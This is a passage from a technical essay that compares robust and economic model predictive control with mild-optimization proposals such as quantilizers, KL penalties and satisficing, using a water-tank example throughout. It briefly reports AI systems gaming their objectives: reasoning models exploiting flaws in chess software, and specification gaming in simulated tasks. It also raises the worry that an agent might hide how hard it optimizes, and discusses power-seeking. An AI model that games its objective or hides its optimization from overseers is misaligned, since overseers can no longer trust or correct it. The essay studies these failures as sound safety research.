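The estimates for the earlier pumping schedules were all equally uncertain, but a learned model is usually less accurate where it has less data. Suppose the planner compares 100 familiar schedules, whose estimated margins have a standard error of 0.1 cm, with 10 unfamiliar ones, whose standard error is 0.5 cm. All 110 schedules actually need the same margin. The planner picks an unfamiliar schedule about 97% of the time, although only one in eleven is unfamiliar, and the chosen margin is on average more than 0.7 cm too small. Optimization therefore favours schedules for which the model is least reliable. Earlier sections described methods that counteract this by widening the tube in poorly modelled regions or keeping the controller out of them.

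Zieglmeier and colleagues studied a controller with a similar weakness. *Data-enabled predictive control* predicts a system's behavior by combining recorded trajectories instead of using equations for the system. The planner chooses the weight of each recording, and the noise in the recordings enters the prediction with the same weights. A combination can therefore look good partly because its noise happens to improve the predicted result. Designers usually add a penalty on large weights, but the researchers show that this reduces the resulting prediction error without removing it.

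Their remedy is to measure the controller's errors while it runs. After each step, the controller stores the difference between its prediction and the actual outcome. It then draws scenarios from these stored errors and requires its next plan to respect the limits under all of them. Because the errors come from plans the optimizer chose, they include the effect of selection, which errors measured on the original recordings would miss. In simulations of a Boeing 747 and of two connected tanks, the method significantly reduced violations compared with the standard controller. It followed its target about as well on the aircraft and better on the tanks.

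The comparison doesn't separate violations caused by selection from those caused by ordinary noise. The scenarios are also drawn repeatedly from a limited store of errors, so drawing more adds no new information about the real system. Once the controller has wider margins, it chooses different plans, whose errors may differ from the stored ones. An adaptive version keeps collecting errors during operation, which helps with gradual changes but can't account for the errors of a kind of plan the controller hasn't tried yet.

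### Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse is one form of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The damage from harder search depends on how often very large errors occur. If true values and errors are independent and follow the same Gaussian distribution, centred on zero, half of any high score is error on average. An option that scores 6 is worth 3 on average and one that scores 10 is worth 5, so more search still helps.

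The *AISC team report* simulates a case in which the spread of the error in the score varies at random from one action to another. Very high scores come mostly from actions with a large spread. Actions with moderately high scores tend to have the best true values, while those with extreme scores are worth little more than an average action. A planner that accounted for this would maximize expected value by choosing an action with a moderately high score.

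Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply such results to general-purpose AI. They define the error as the difference between the objective a developer writes down and what the developer wants. If large errors are rarer than large true values, optimization stays useful. As large errors become more common, further optimization first stops helping and then does harm. They mention an experiment in which reasoning models, told to win at chess, often exploited flaws in the game's software once they inferred that they could not beat their opponent by legal play.

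One argument for limiting optimization is that developers cannot know in advance where further optimization becomes harmful, because nobody can write down the intended goal precisely enough to measure the error. Developers could stop optimization early to leave a safety margin, or restrict what the model can represent. Quantilizers are another way to limit the search.

Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical results behind this argument cover only particular families of distributions. Their view that the harmful case is a plausible default is a judgement. The argument also makes their remedy hard to apply, because a developer who does not know where the danger point is cannot tell how large the margin should be.

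The scenario approach can quantify the benefit of restricting the optimizer. With 1,000 scenarios, reducing the decision variables from 100 to 10 lowers the bound on expected violations from 10% to 1%. The calculation only works with a correct limit and a way to check whether each sampled disturbance breaks it. A level gauge is enough for the tank, but a developer has no comparable instrument for measuring how far a written objective departs from the intended one.

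## Which parts of a controller hold it back?

A controller can stay well inside its limits without a safety margin if its objective doesn't push it toward them. Four other features of an ordinary controller can also restrain it: a target it can reach exactly, a short horizon, actuators of limited power, and a program it cannot change. Most controllers have several of these features, so it is easy to mistakenly attribute their effects to the safety margin.

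### A level to hold or a yield to raise

*Tracking MPC* penalizes distance from a set point. Suppose the tank has a set point of 6 cm, a stage cost of (x − 6)² and no margin. The planner always chooses u(k) = 6 − x(k), so from a level of 5 it pumps in 1. Under the four disturbances that made the yield planner overflow twice, the level goes to 6.5, 6.4, 5.4 and 6.8. The predicted cost at the set point is zero, the lowest possible, so a stronger solver would not change the plan.

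*Economic MPC* directly optimizes the economic performance of the process instead of tracking a set point (Rawlings, Angeli and Bates, 2012, *Fundamentals of Economic Model Predictive Control*). The tank's yield objective is an example of an economic objective. The table below shows the effect of changing one part of the controller at a time, using the Gaussian disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.4 cm. Each controller plans from the measured level.

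| Controller | Average level | Steps that overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Track 6 cm, no margin | 6.00 cm | practically none |
| Track 6 cm, 95% margin | 6.00 cm | practically none |
| Track 10 cm, no margin | 10.00 cm | 50% |
| Maximize yield, no margin | 10.00 cm | 50% |
| The same, with a one-step horizon | 10.00 cm | 50% |
| The same, with the pump limited to 2 cm per step | 10.00 cm | 50% |
| Maximize yield, 95% margin | 9.34 cm | 5% |

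A tracking controller is only as cautious as its set point. With a set point of 10, the tracker chooses the same inputs as the yield planner once the level is within reach of the limit. *Economic Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, 2022) describes the usual industrial arrangement, in which an upper layer optimizes a steady-state economic model and a lower layer tracks the resulting set points. *MPC Part I* (Jones, Borrelli and Morari, 2015) notes that set points in classical control were well away from the limits, which made operation worse. *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust* (Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright, 2011) notes that the economic layer often puts the operating point on the boundary of the permitted inputs.

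Economic MPC can also leave the best steady operating point altogether. If every plan must end at that point, Rawlings shows, the long-run average cost is no higher than the cost of staying there. But some nonlinear systems run more cheaply in a cycle than at any steady point, and an economic controller would then be expected to destabilize even a stable operating point to gain the difference. A condition called *strict dissipativity* rules this out:

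```
λ(f(x,u)) − λ(x)  ≤  ℓ(x,u) − ℓ(xs,us) − ρ(x)
```

Here f(x,u) is the next state, (xs,us) is the best steady point, and ρ is positive everywhere except at xs. The function λ acts like stored energy. It returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so summing the inequality over the cycle shows that the cycle has a higher total cost than staying at xs. The tank meets the condition with λ equal to zero, because no permitted level gives a higher yield than 10 cm does.

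Rawlings compares a tracking controller with an economic controller on a simplified building-cooling problem in which the price of electricity varies over the day. Both started away from the cheapest daily cycle. The tracking controller, which penalized any departure from that cycle, had a cost of 167.43, compared with 161.51 for the economic controller. A heating and cooling plant at Stanford University has used economic optimization since 2015, making a new ten-day plan every 15 minutes. The optimization cut operating costs by 10% to 15% compared with the best team of trained operators.

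Engineers sometimes give up part of this gain on purpose. Rawlings notes that much equipment is not built for strongly unsteady operation and that operators may not accept it. In *Enforcing Convergence in Nonlinear Economic MPC*, Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings trade some long-run performance for convergence to a steady point. One way is to add a tracking penalty to the economic cost. For the tank, minimizing −x + c(x − 6)² gives a level of 6 + 1/(2c), which is 7 cm when c is 0.5. The level rises to 10 cm when c is 0.125, and weakening the penalty further does not change it.

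### The horizon, the pump and the program

A short horizon made no difference in the table because each centimetre of level adds to the yield immediately. Horizon length matters when the gain comes late. Suppose the controller could order a better valve, which would reduce yield by 10 cm during installation and add 0.5 cm at every later step. The valve would take 20 steps to make up that loss, so a three-step planner would never order it, but a 100-step planner would.

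A terminal cost can remove this restraint. If it accurately values everything beyond the horizon, even a one-step planner would order the valve. A short horizon can also keep a controller from taking precautions, as with the car that doesn't plan far enough ahead to brake in time. Liu and colleagues note that MPC without a terminal cost may need a longer horizon just to be stable.

Actuator limits hold even when the program is wrong. The pump cannot exceed 3 cm per step whatever the planner computes, while the tank's level limit holds only if the controller enforces it. If a fault ran the pump at full power from a level of 5 cm, with no disturbances, the tank would overflow on the second step. With a pump limited to 1 cm per step, it would overflow on the sixth, giving an operator more time to notice. A pump weaker than this could not offset every disturbance between −1 and 1, so the controller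 would lose its robust guarantee.

The tank's controller is also restricted to choosing one number, and no value of that number changes its objective, limits, level gauge or code. It therefore lacks the option that a satisficer would need to rewrite itself into a maximizer.

The set point of 6 depends on this narrowness to hold the planner back. Because the target is reachable, it stops the planner from pushing the level up, but it does not stop it from using every available means to hold the level still. With random disturbances, the expected cost of aiming for 6 is 0.16, the variance of the disturbance. A planner that minimized expected cost could therefore lower this cost by making the disturbances smaller. If it also controlled a neighbouring process that leaked into the tank, it might shut that process down to hold the level steadier.

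The margin differs from these other restraints because it follows the size of the model's errors. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, set the margin large enough to cover a share 1 − δ of past prediction errors, and adjust δ after every step:

```
δ(k+1) = δ(k) + γ ( α − L(k) )
```

α is the target rate of misses and γ is the size of the adjustment. L is 0 if the latest error was within the margin, 1 if it was outside but the system stayed within its limits, and more than 1 if the system broke a limit, in proportion to the harm. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, each accurate prediction raises δ by 0.005 and each miss lowers it by at least 0.095. A long run of accurate predictions therefore shrinks the margin, however hard the planner pushes its objective. With a perfect forecast the yield planner would need no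 margin and would hold the tank at exactly 10 cm, while the tracker would stay at 6.

### Feasibility implies stability

The proofs that MPC brings a system to its target used to assume that the solver finds the best plan. For nonlinear models it often cannot, at least in the time available. Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings (1999), in *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)*, showed that under mild conditions the controller does not need the best plan. Pannocchia and colleagues work with conditions of this kind:

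- The model and costs are continuous, the system can rest at the target, and the cost is zero there and grows with distance from it.
- The controller starts with a permitted plan that ends in the terminal set.
- The terminal controller keeps the state in that set and lowers the terminal cost by at least the stage cost at each step.
- Every new plan is permitted, and costs no more than the previous plan with its first input removed and one step of the terminal controller added.
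- Very close to the target, the plan costs no more than the terminal cost of the current state. This stops the controller from starting at the target, wandering off and coming back.

For the tank, let the set point be 6 and the stage cost (x − 6)² + u². The terminal set runs from 3 to 9 cm, the terminal cost is 2(x − 6)², and the terminal controller pumps straight to 6. From a level of 9 the best three-step plan costs 14.6. A lazier plan that drains 1 cm per step costs 17. With no disturbances, and no solver at all after the first step, the lazy plan runs as follows:

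| Step | Level | Cost of the remaining plan | Stage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

At each step, the plan's total cost falls by the stage cost of the step just taken. Since the total cannot fall below zero, the stage costs must shrink towards zero, and only the target has a stage cost of zero. At step 1, any other permitted plan with a total cost of 7 or less would also have worked.

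The falling cost matters only for reaching the target. Staying within the limits requires only that each plan be permitted, as in robust MPC. With a yield objective, the cost argument can fail because the cost of the shifted plan changes by ℓ(xs,us) − ℓ(x,u), which may be positive or negative. The tank still stays within its limits because the plans are still permitted.

Optimality does not add robustness either. Pannocchia and colleagues prove that suboptimal MPC withstands small disturbances and measurement errors as well as optimal MPC does, a conclusion they call somewhat surprising. Allan, Bates and colleagues point out in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (2016) that some forms of MPC have no guaranteed robustness.

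Engineers use this freedom mainly to save computing time. For part of a large cooling problem, Rawlings stopped the solver after two minutes and accepted a plan within 0.2% of the optimum. A solver that stops early may also return a plan that slightly breaks a limit. *Linear model predictive control based on approximate optimal control inputs* (2013) tightens the limits to leave a margin for this error. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (2026) instead checks beforehand that every plan the solver might return, from any permitted state, leads to another permitted state.

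A neural network can replace the solver. In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023), the network proposes a sequence of inputs, and the controller uses a model to check whether the sequence meets every limit. If it does, the controller uses either the proposal or the backup left over from the previous step, whichever scores better on the control objective. Otherwise it uses the backup. The controller in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) applies the same rule and solves no optimization problem during operation. The check and the backup keep the system within its limits however unreliable the network is, provided that the model used for checking is correct.

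The guarantee would also hold if the controller optimized less strongly among the permitted plans. In the robust tank with the gradual caps, the permitted inputs at a level of 7 cm run from −3 to 2. Picking one at random gives an average planned level of 6.5 cm. Picking at random from the top tenth, as a quantilizer would, gives an average of 8.75 cm, and full optimization gives 9 cm. All three methods keep the real level at or below 10 cm for every allowed disturbance.

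None of these parts corrects for a badly specified constraint set. If someone entered a cap of 11 cm by mistake, all inputs from −3 to 3 would be permitted at a level of 8 cm. The top tenth of those inputs would bring the expected level to between 10.4 and 11 cm, and with the Gaussian disturbance the tank would overflow about 95% of the time.

### Satisficing control

Some control theorists have made "good enough" the basis of a design method. Goodrich, Stirling and Frost (1998), in *A Theory of Satisficing Decisions and Control*, give each possible input two scores. *Accuracy* measures how well it serves the goal, and *liability* measures what it costs or risks. They scale each score to add up to 1 over all the inputs considered, then keep every input for which

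```
accuracy(u)  ≥  b × liability(u)
```

A larger b rejects more inputs. In principle the designer may use any input that remains.

Suppose the tank is at 8 cm, the set point is 6 cm, and the controller considers draining between 0 and 2 cm. Accuracy falls with the square of the next level's distance from the set point, and liability is proportional to u². With b = 1, draining any amount up to 1.33 cm is good enough, including draining nothing, which has no liability. A controller could therefore satisfy the rule at every step while leaving the tank at 8 cm forever.

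Goodrich and colleagues therefore add a second test, which removes an input if another is better on one score and no worse on the other. In their linear example, they then choose the input that maximizes accuracy minus b times liability, which for the tank means draining 0.67 cm. They prove that, for suitably shaped scores, every input that passes the second test maximizes this difference for some b, so choosing among these inputs amounts to choosing the weight b and then optimizing. Their controller planned only one step ahead, and its cost function value was about 4% higher than the optimal controller's.

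Curtis and Beard (2004), in *Satisficing*, build on a *control Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the target that some input can always reduce. Under their rule, as *A Satisficing Control Design Framework with Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2020) explains, an input is good enough if it reduces this measure fast enough to justify its cost, and any controller that uses only such inputs is stabilizing. If the measure for the tank is 2(x − 6)² and must fall by at least the stage cost (x − 6)² + u², the controller must drain between 0.67 and 2 cm when the level is 8 cm. At any level within 3 cm of the target, it must remove between a third and all of the deviation. The terminal controller in suboptimal MPC must meet the same condition.

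Operations researchers use "satisficing" for something closer to robust optimization. In *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021), the planner accepts a target cost above the lowest cost estimated from the data, and uses the slack to find a plan whose cost rises above the target as slowly as possible as the model's error grows. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) proves that, under certain convexity conditions, every plan chosen this way also solves an ordinary robust optimization problem for some size of error.

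Satisficing control appears to have had a small, mostly academic following. Its originators combined it with fuzzy logic in *Model Predictive Satisficing Fuzzy Logic Control* (1999). Others used the set of good-enough inputs to correct controllers that performed well but had no proof of stability. *Ensuring stability of state-dependent Riccati equation controllers via satisficing* replaces such a controller's input with the nearest one in the set, and *Stable Nonlinear Predictive Control for Fast Constrained Systems* (Youssef, 2006) combines satisficing with a fast predictive controller for the same reason. According to the 2020 framework, the theory left open which of the good-enough inputs a controller should apply. The framework's algorithm picks the one with the best performance.

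## Are these controllers mild optimizers?

The case that robust and chance-constrained controllers are mild optimizers has three premises:

1. Controllers and mild optimizers both accept a lower score than their model says they could get, because the model may be wrong.
2. Both work out how much to give up by solving a worst-case problem.
3. Systems that hold back for the same reason and by the same method protect against the same failures.

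A tube controller and a quantilizer both solve a worst-case problem, and both score lower than they otherwise could. The tube controller protects against the worst disturbance and the quantilizer against the worst flaw in its objective, and neither method protects against both. A tube controller is also not a mild optimizer by the definition used here, because it optimizes as hard as its solver allows within its tightened limits.

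### What a quantilizer guarantees

Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers assumes that each action a has a score U(a) and a nonnegative hidden cost c(a) that the score leaves out. The designer doesn't know which actions are costly, only that the expected hidden cost under the trusted distribution D is at most k. For the tank, D might describe the levels that experienced operators choose, and k would be small because those operators rarely do harm.

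A quantilizer discards all but the top fraction q of D and scales up the rest, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Multiplying by the hidden costs and adding up gives the bound:

```
Q(a)    ≤  D(a) / q          for every action a
E_Q[c]  ≤  E_D[c] / q  ≤  k / q
```

MIRI explains that with q = 0.1, the expected hidden cost is at most 10 times what it would be under D. With q = 0.01, it is at most 100 times.

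No strategy with the same worst-case bound gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer. Suppose a strategy makes one action t times as likely as it is under D. If the whole hidden cost comes from that action, the strategy's expected cost is t times k. To keep the worst case at k/q, a strategy must keep every action at or below 1/q times its original probability. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within this limit by raising the highest-scoring actions to 1/q times their original probability until the probabilities add up to 1. A maximizer puts all its probability on one action. If D covers a continuous range, such as the levels in the tank, that action has zero probability under D and the maximizer's worst case has no bound.

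Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the quantilizer's task as a max-min problem, much like the one in min-max MPC:

```
robust MPC     maximize over plans u
               the minimum over disturbances w in W
               of  score(u, w),  with every limit kept for every w

quantilizer    maximize over strategies P
               the minimum over costs c ≥ 0 with E_D[c] ≤ k
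               of  E_P[ U(a) − c(a) ]
```

The engineer must know how large a disturbance can be, but not how often it occurs. The quantilizer's designer needs a distribution of actions that does little harm on average, but doesn't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. This makes the quantilizer better suited to flawed objectives, because designers can't set limits for problems they haven't thought of.

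The quantilizer's bound depends on the hidden cost never being negative. Carey shows that if the score can leave out both benefits and harms of any size, only copying D exactly has a guarantee. Suppose the tank's operators choose levels uniformly between 0 and 8 cm. Levels below 2 cm let a crew clean a sensor, a hidden benefit worth 10 cm of yield, and levels above 6 cm do hidden damage worth 10 cm of yield. Under D these cancel, so the average hidden cost is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 chooses only levels above 6 cm, so it loses 10 cm of yield to hidden damage every time.

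### Penalties and adversaries

Worst-case problems also turn up where nobody put them in deliberately. A common way to restrain a learning agent is to subtract a penalty for straying from a reference policy. The usual penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of log(P(a)/D(a)) over actions drawn from the agent's policy P. It is zero when P equals the reference D and grows as P puts more weight on actions that are rare under D. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that this penalty is equivalent to an imaginary opponent who tampers with the reward. For a single decision, the result is

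```
max over P of   E_P[U] − (1/β) KL(P ‖ D)

    =   max over P of   min over Δ of   E_P[U − Δ]
        where Δ must satisfy  E_D[ exp(βΔ) ] ≤ 1
```

Here Δ(a) is the amount the adversary takes off the reward for action a, and 1/β is the strength of the penalty. The constraint means that the adversary can lower some rewards only by raising others, and the exponential makes large cuts expensive. The best policy and the worst tampering are

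```
P(a)  proportional to  D(a) exp(β U(a))
Δ(a)  =  (1/β) log( P(a) / D(a) )
```

The adversary therefore takes the most from the actions whose probability the agent has raised most.

For the tank, let D again be uniform from 0 to 8 cm, let the score be the level, and let β be 1. The agent then plans a level of 7.00 cm on average. The adversary takes 2.08 cm off the value of level 8 and adds 1.92 cm to the value of level 4. It adjusts the other levels too, so that every level is worth 5.92 cm and the agent has nothing to gain by changing its policy. The agent's expected score is at least 5.92 cm under any tampering that satisfies the constraint.

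*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* proves a similar equivalence for a broader class of penalties. Brekelmans and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid, with a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and a loss of 1 for stepping in water. An agent with a strong penalty could withstand large changes to the reward but achieved a lower value on its penalized objective, while one with a weak penalty behaved almost like an ordinary maximizer and could withstand only small changes.

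Control theorists use the same identity with the roles reversed. *Risk-sensitive control* minimizes the average of an exponential of the cost, which gives bad outcomes extra weight:

```
(1/γ) log E_θ[ exp(γ × cost) ]
    =   max over ν of   E_ν[cost] − (1/γ) KL(ν ‖ θ)
```

θ is the distribution of disturbances in the engineer's model, ν is one chosen by an adversary, and γ is the degree of risk aversion. Here the KL term restrains the adversary, who pays for making the disturbances less plausible. Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control*, turn this into a guarantee. Under any true distribution ν, the ordinary expected cost is at most the risk-sensitive cost under the model plus (1/γ) KL(ν ‖ θ).

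Suppose a tank controller aims for 6 cm, its cost is the squared error, and the engineer believes the disturbance is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.4 cm. The expected cost is then 0.16, and with γ = 1 the risk-sensitive cost is 0.19. If the true standard deviation is 0.6 cm, the KL term adds 0.22, so the expected cost is guaranteed to be at most 0.41, and it is actually 0.36. If γ is 3.125 or more, the risk-sensitive cost is infinite for every plan. Moehle (2021) calls this neurotic breakdown in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*.

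The guarantee of Dupuis and colleagues is useful only if everything that can happen in reality has some probability under the model. For the continuous-time systems they study, the guarantee therefore covers errors in the system's average motion but not in the strength of its noise. Similarly, a quantilizer must never choose an action that never occurs under D, because such an action could have unlimited hidden cost without affecting k.

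*Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) derives a deterministic game of this kind for certain systems in which the disturbance enters the dynamics and the cost linearly. Moehle uses such a game as a practical approximation in MPC. The planner searches for the single disturbance sequence that maximizes the cost minus a penalty for implausibility, and plans as if that sequence will happen. In a simulation of a battery supplying an uncertain load, this method reduced the risk of a very bad outcome with almost no effect on average performance.

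The same method would leave the yield-maximizing tank with no margin, because it selects the disturbance as though the planner will have its value in advance. Near the limit, a planner given the value of a disturbance between −1 and 1 can cancel it and hold the level at exactly 10, so no disturbance raises the cost. The method then selects the most plausible disturbance, zero, and the controller aims for 10. A tube gives the tank a margin because it has to work for every disturbance, including ones measured too late to cancel.

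In a reply to Jeremy Gillen's forum post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a commenter notes that almost every reasonable form of regularization is optimal for some robust problem. We therefore learn little about what a method is for by finding a worst-case problem that it solves. The commenter asks which of these problems we want solved in practice.

### The damage band

Suppose planned levels from 7.9 to 8.0 cm cause damage that nobody modelled, perhaps because a valve starts to chatter there. The tube planner with a constant cap aims for exactly 8 cm, so once its planned level reaches the cap, it stays in this band. The planner's margin still prevents overflow, as intended.

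The table compares it with three other ways to choose a planned level. The operators choose uniformly from 0 to 8, and the other two methods use the operators' choices as their trusted distribution. The last column counts the damage as equal to losing 20 cm of yield.

| Planner | Average planned level | Choices in the damage band | Average yield minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 4.00 cm | 1.25% | 3.75 cm |
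| Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | 7.00 cm | 5% | 6.00 cm |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 7.00 cm | 9.5% | 5.10 cm |
| Tube planner | 8.00 cm | 100% | −12.00 cm |

The quantilizer chooses uniformly between 6 and 8 cm. It hits the band four times as often as the operators do, which is the most its bound allows. The agent with the KL penalty has the same average level but hits the band nearly twice as often as the quantilizer, because it makes levels near 8 cm about eight times as likely as the operators do. The KL agent's guarantee doesn't cover this damage, because with β = 1 the adversary can lower the reward in such a narrow band by at most 4.4 cm, and the damage lowers it by 20 cm.

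Widening the tube planner's margin would not solve the problem, because it would only move the single point the planner aims for. With a cap of 7.5, the planner would avoid this band but would always hit one from 7.4 to 7.5. A chance-constrained planner with a cap of 9.24 also aims for a single point.

A quantilizer without a tube has the opposite weakness. If the operators choose uniformly from 0 to 10, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 chooses between 7.5 and 10, so 80% of its choices are above the safe cap of 8, compared with 20% of the operators' choices. A quantilizer protects against disturbances only as much as its trusted distribution does, and it can multiply the remaining risk by 1/q.

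The quantilizer in the table has both protections because all its choices are at or below the cap. The tube's guarantee holds for any permitted plan, so a designer can quantilize over those plans, which here lowers the average yield by another 1 cm.

#### Repeated choices

The guarantee of recursive feasibility is designed for a controller that chooses again at every step, whereas the quantilizer's bound covers one draw. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

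Suppose the damage occurs only after ten planned levels in a row above 6 cm. Operators who choose independently at each step have about a one in a million chance of planning such a run in any given ten steps. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 that draws separately at each step plans one every time, because it never plans a level below 6 cm. Each choice is at most four times as likely as under D, but a sequence of ten can be 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely. Quantilizing over whole ten-step plans would keep the factor to at most four. But the planner would then have to follow the plan it drew, whereas MPC discards most of each plan and replans.

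#### Where the errors are

Randomizing is useful only if hidden damage is more likely at the points an optimizer would choose. Suppose the damaging band is equally likely to be any of the 80 0.1-cm-wide bands between 0 and 8 cm. The tube planner then has a 1.25% chance of aiming at it, and the quantilizer's average chance of hitting it is also 1.25%. The quantilizer would give up 1 cm of yield without reducing the expected damage.

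Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, make this point about agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. Randomizing helps in their examples because the agent prefers exactly the faulty states, whose falsely high reward attracts it. It would achieve nothing if the faulty states were scattered at random. Their version of a quantilizer visits every state and then settles in one chosen at random from those with a high observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are faulty, it loses at most about 6% of the best possible reward in the long run, while the ordinary agents they analyse can lose almost all of it. The 6% bound assumes that the agent can reach and stay in any state, and that high-reward states are common enough.

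How an agent randomizes also matters. In one of their examples, a single action leads to a good state and many others lead to a faulty state that looks slightly better. An agent that favours actions by their apparent value, as one with a KL penalty and a uniform reference does, ends up in the faulty state almost every time. Their quantilizer draws from states instead of actions, so it chooses the good state half the time. A quantilizer that drew uniformly from the best-looking actions would do no better than the KL agent.

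The disturbances a controller models, such as wind and leaking valves, differ from the faulty rewards because they don't usually depend on which plan the controller chooses. Errors in a learned model or a written objective are more like those rewards, because optimization favours plans that the errors make look good.

### Two tests for mildness

Arbital's description of mild optimization suggests testing whether the agent stops when the task is done, and whether it could approve of building a maximizer to do its work. The tank's controller can't build anything, so for the second test we assume it can also hand the pump to a more powerful optimizer.

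| Agent | Does it stop? | Could it approve a maximizer? |
|---|---|---|
| Yield planner with a tube | No. It takes every further gain its limits allow. | Yes, if its model predicts more yield within the limits. |
| Tracking controller | It stops changing the level at its target, but would still reduce variation if it could. | Yes, if its model predicts a lower expected cost. |
| Satisficer | It may stop, but nothing requires it to. | Yes, if the result meets the threshold. |
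| Quantilizer | It carries on at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. | Yes, but at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. |

The margin doesn't help the tube planner with either test. The planner's limits apply to the tank's level, and a more powerful optimizer might keep the level within them while doing something harmful elsewhere in the plant. An engineer could add a limit that forbids the harmful action, but would have to think of that action first.

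The limit on how often a quantilizer does something unwanted depends on its trusted distribution. Suppose that distribution is the behavior of people who are asked to paint one car pink, and that 1% of the time they go on to paint a second. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would paint a second car at most 10% of the time, even if its score rewarded every extra car. If operators would hand over the pump once in 100,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 would hand it over at most 4 times in 100,000. For a controller that acts every second, that could still be three or four times a day, so the rate under the trusted distribution would have to be far lower.

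Drawing plans at random doesn't make an agent mild if the distribution contains many dangerous ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses a quantilizer whose trusted distribution is uniform over the available outcomes. Relabelling the outcomes and the utility function together changes the quantilizer's choices in the same way. Maximizers share this property, and the thesis uses it to argue that for most goals such decision rules tend to favour options that keep more outcomes within reach.

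One objection on Arbital is that a quantilizer may aim too low, because it will tend to fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very unlikely under the status quo. Gillen accepts that quantilizers may sometimes build maximizers, and suggests penalizing policies that gain much more power than the quantilizer would be expected to. One reply, which cites then-unpublished work, is that quantilizers can be made stable in this respect.

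### How much should a system optimize?

Gillen proposes that an agent should optimize only as hard as the reliability of its objective justifies. The agent's estimate of what people want comes with a *generalization bound*, an upper limit on the estimate's average error in situations like those the agent learned from. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value given that bound.

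For the tank, Taylor's simpler kind of bound shows how this works. With levels from 0 to 8, a quantilizer's average level is 8 − 4q, and its expected hidden cost is at most k/q. Its guaranteed score is therefore

```
8 − 4q − k/q,     which is highest when  q = √k / 2
```

If the average hidden cost under D is at most 0.25 cm, the best choice is q = 0.25, which gives an average level of 7 cm and a guaranteed score of 6 cm. If the engineer can lower that bound to 0.01 cm, the best q falls to 0.05, the average level rises to 7.8 cm and the guaranteed score rises to 7.6 cm. Better knowledge therefore allows stronger optimization, just as it allows smaller margins in learning-based MPC. Under Gillen's own bound, the best policy sometimes also leaves out the highest-scoring options because their estimates are too noisy, so it is not a quantilizer.

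Evidence that hidden damage is small requires many records. If the damage never exceeds 20 cm of yield, an engineer who wants 95% confidence needs about 240 damage-free records to justify q = 0.25, and about 6,000 to justify q = 0.05. Whoever checks the records must also be able to recognize the damage. Gillen counts this among the main open problems, since training data can cover only outcomes that people can evaluate. Another is that an agent trained to optimize softly might learn to hide how hard it is optimizing.

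A reply to Gillen argues that it will always be tempting to let the agent optimize a little more. In the damage-band example, halving q from 0.25 to 0.125 raises the average level by 0.5 cm and doubles the rate of damage to 10%. Halving it again adds only 0.25 cm and doubles the rate to 20%. The operators would see the extra yield at once but might not notice the damage for some time. Gillen answers that calculating q from a bound instead of picking it by hand may reduce the temptation, but accepts that people will still be tempted to bypass the limit on capability. Plant operators did something similar when they used steadier control to move their targets closer to the limits.

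*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that does not maximize. It receives an *aspiration*, a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of several measures, such as buying ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. At each step, the agent divides its aspiration among possible actions and next states so that every part remains achievable and the average stays inside the original set. This closely resembles recursive feasibility, and it relies on a known model of a finite environment in which no state can recur. Because many policies meet the aspiration, the designer can favour cautious actions.

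An aspiration gives the agent no reason to push a measure beyond the set, but it limits only the expected total. A planner asked for an average level between 5 and 6 cm could choose 1 cm half the time and 10 cm the other half. When it chose 10 cm, the real level would exceed the limit about half the time. An agent asked for one pink car could paint none or two with equal probability. The separate safety criteria have to rule out such choices. Dima and colleagues also mention that aspirations can come from a higher-level planner that maximizes, much as the economic layer in a plant passes set points to a tracking controller. In that case, the whole system might not be mild even if the lower layer is.

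Limiting optimization is likely to reduce performance, as Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety points out. This matters if developers are competing, because a less restrained system may look better on every measure they track. However, the lost performance may not be real. In the damage-band example, the tube planner's measured yield is 1 cm higher than the quantilizer's, but its yield after subtracting damage is 18 cm lower.

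Carey's experiments give this reply some support. In each of three simulated tasks, the agent saw a flawed score:

- In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but its score measured only how far right it was. The optimizer stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing.
- In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward and got a score for leaning forward. The optimizer leaned until it fell over.
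- In a pinball game, the optimizer collected points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the researchers had decided to count as cheating.

The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They did better than the optimizers on the true objective in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. Only the pinball task met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee, so the results don't follow the theory closely.

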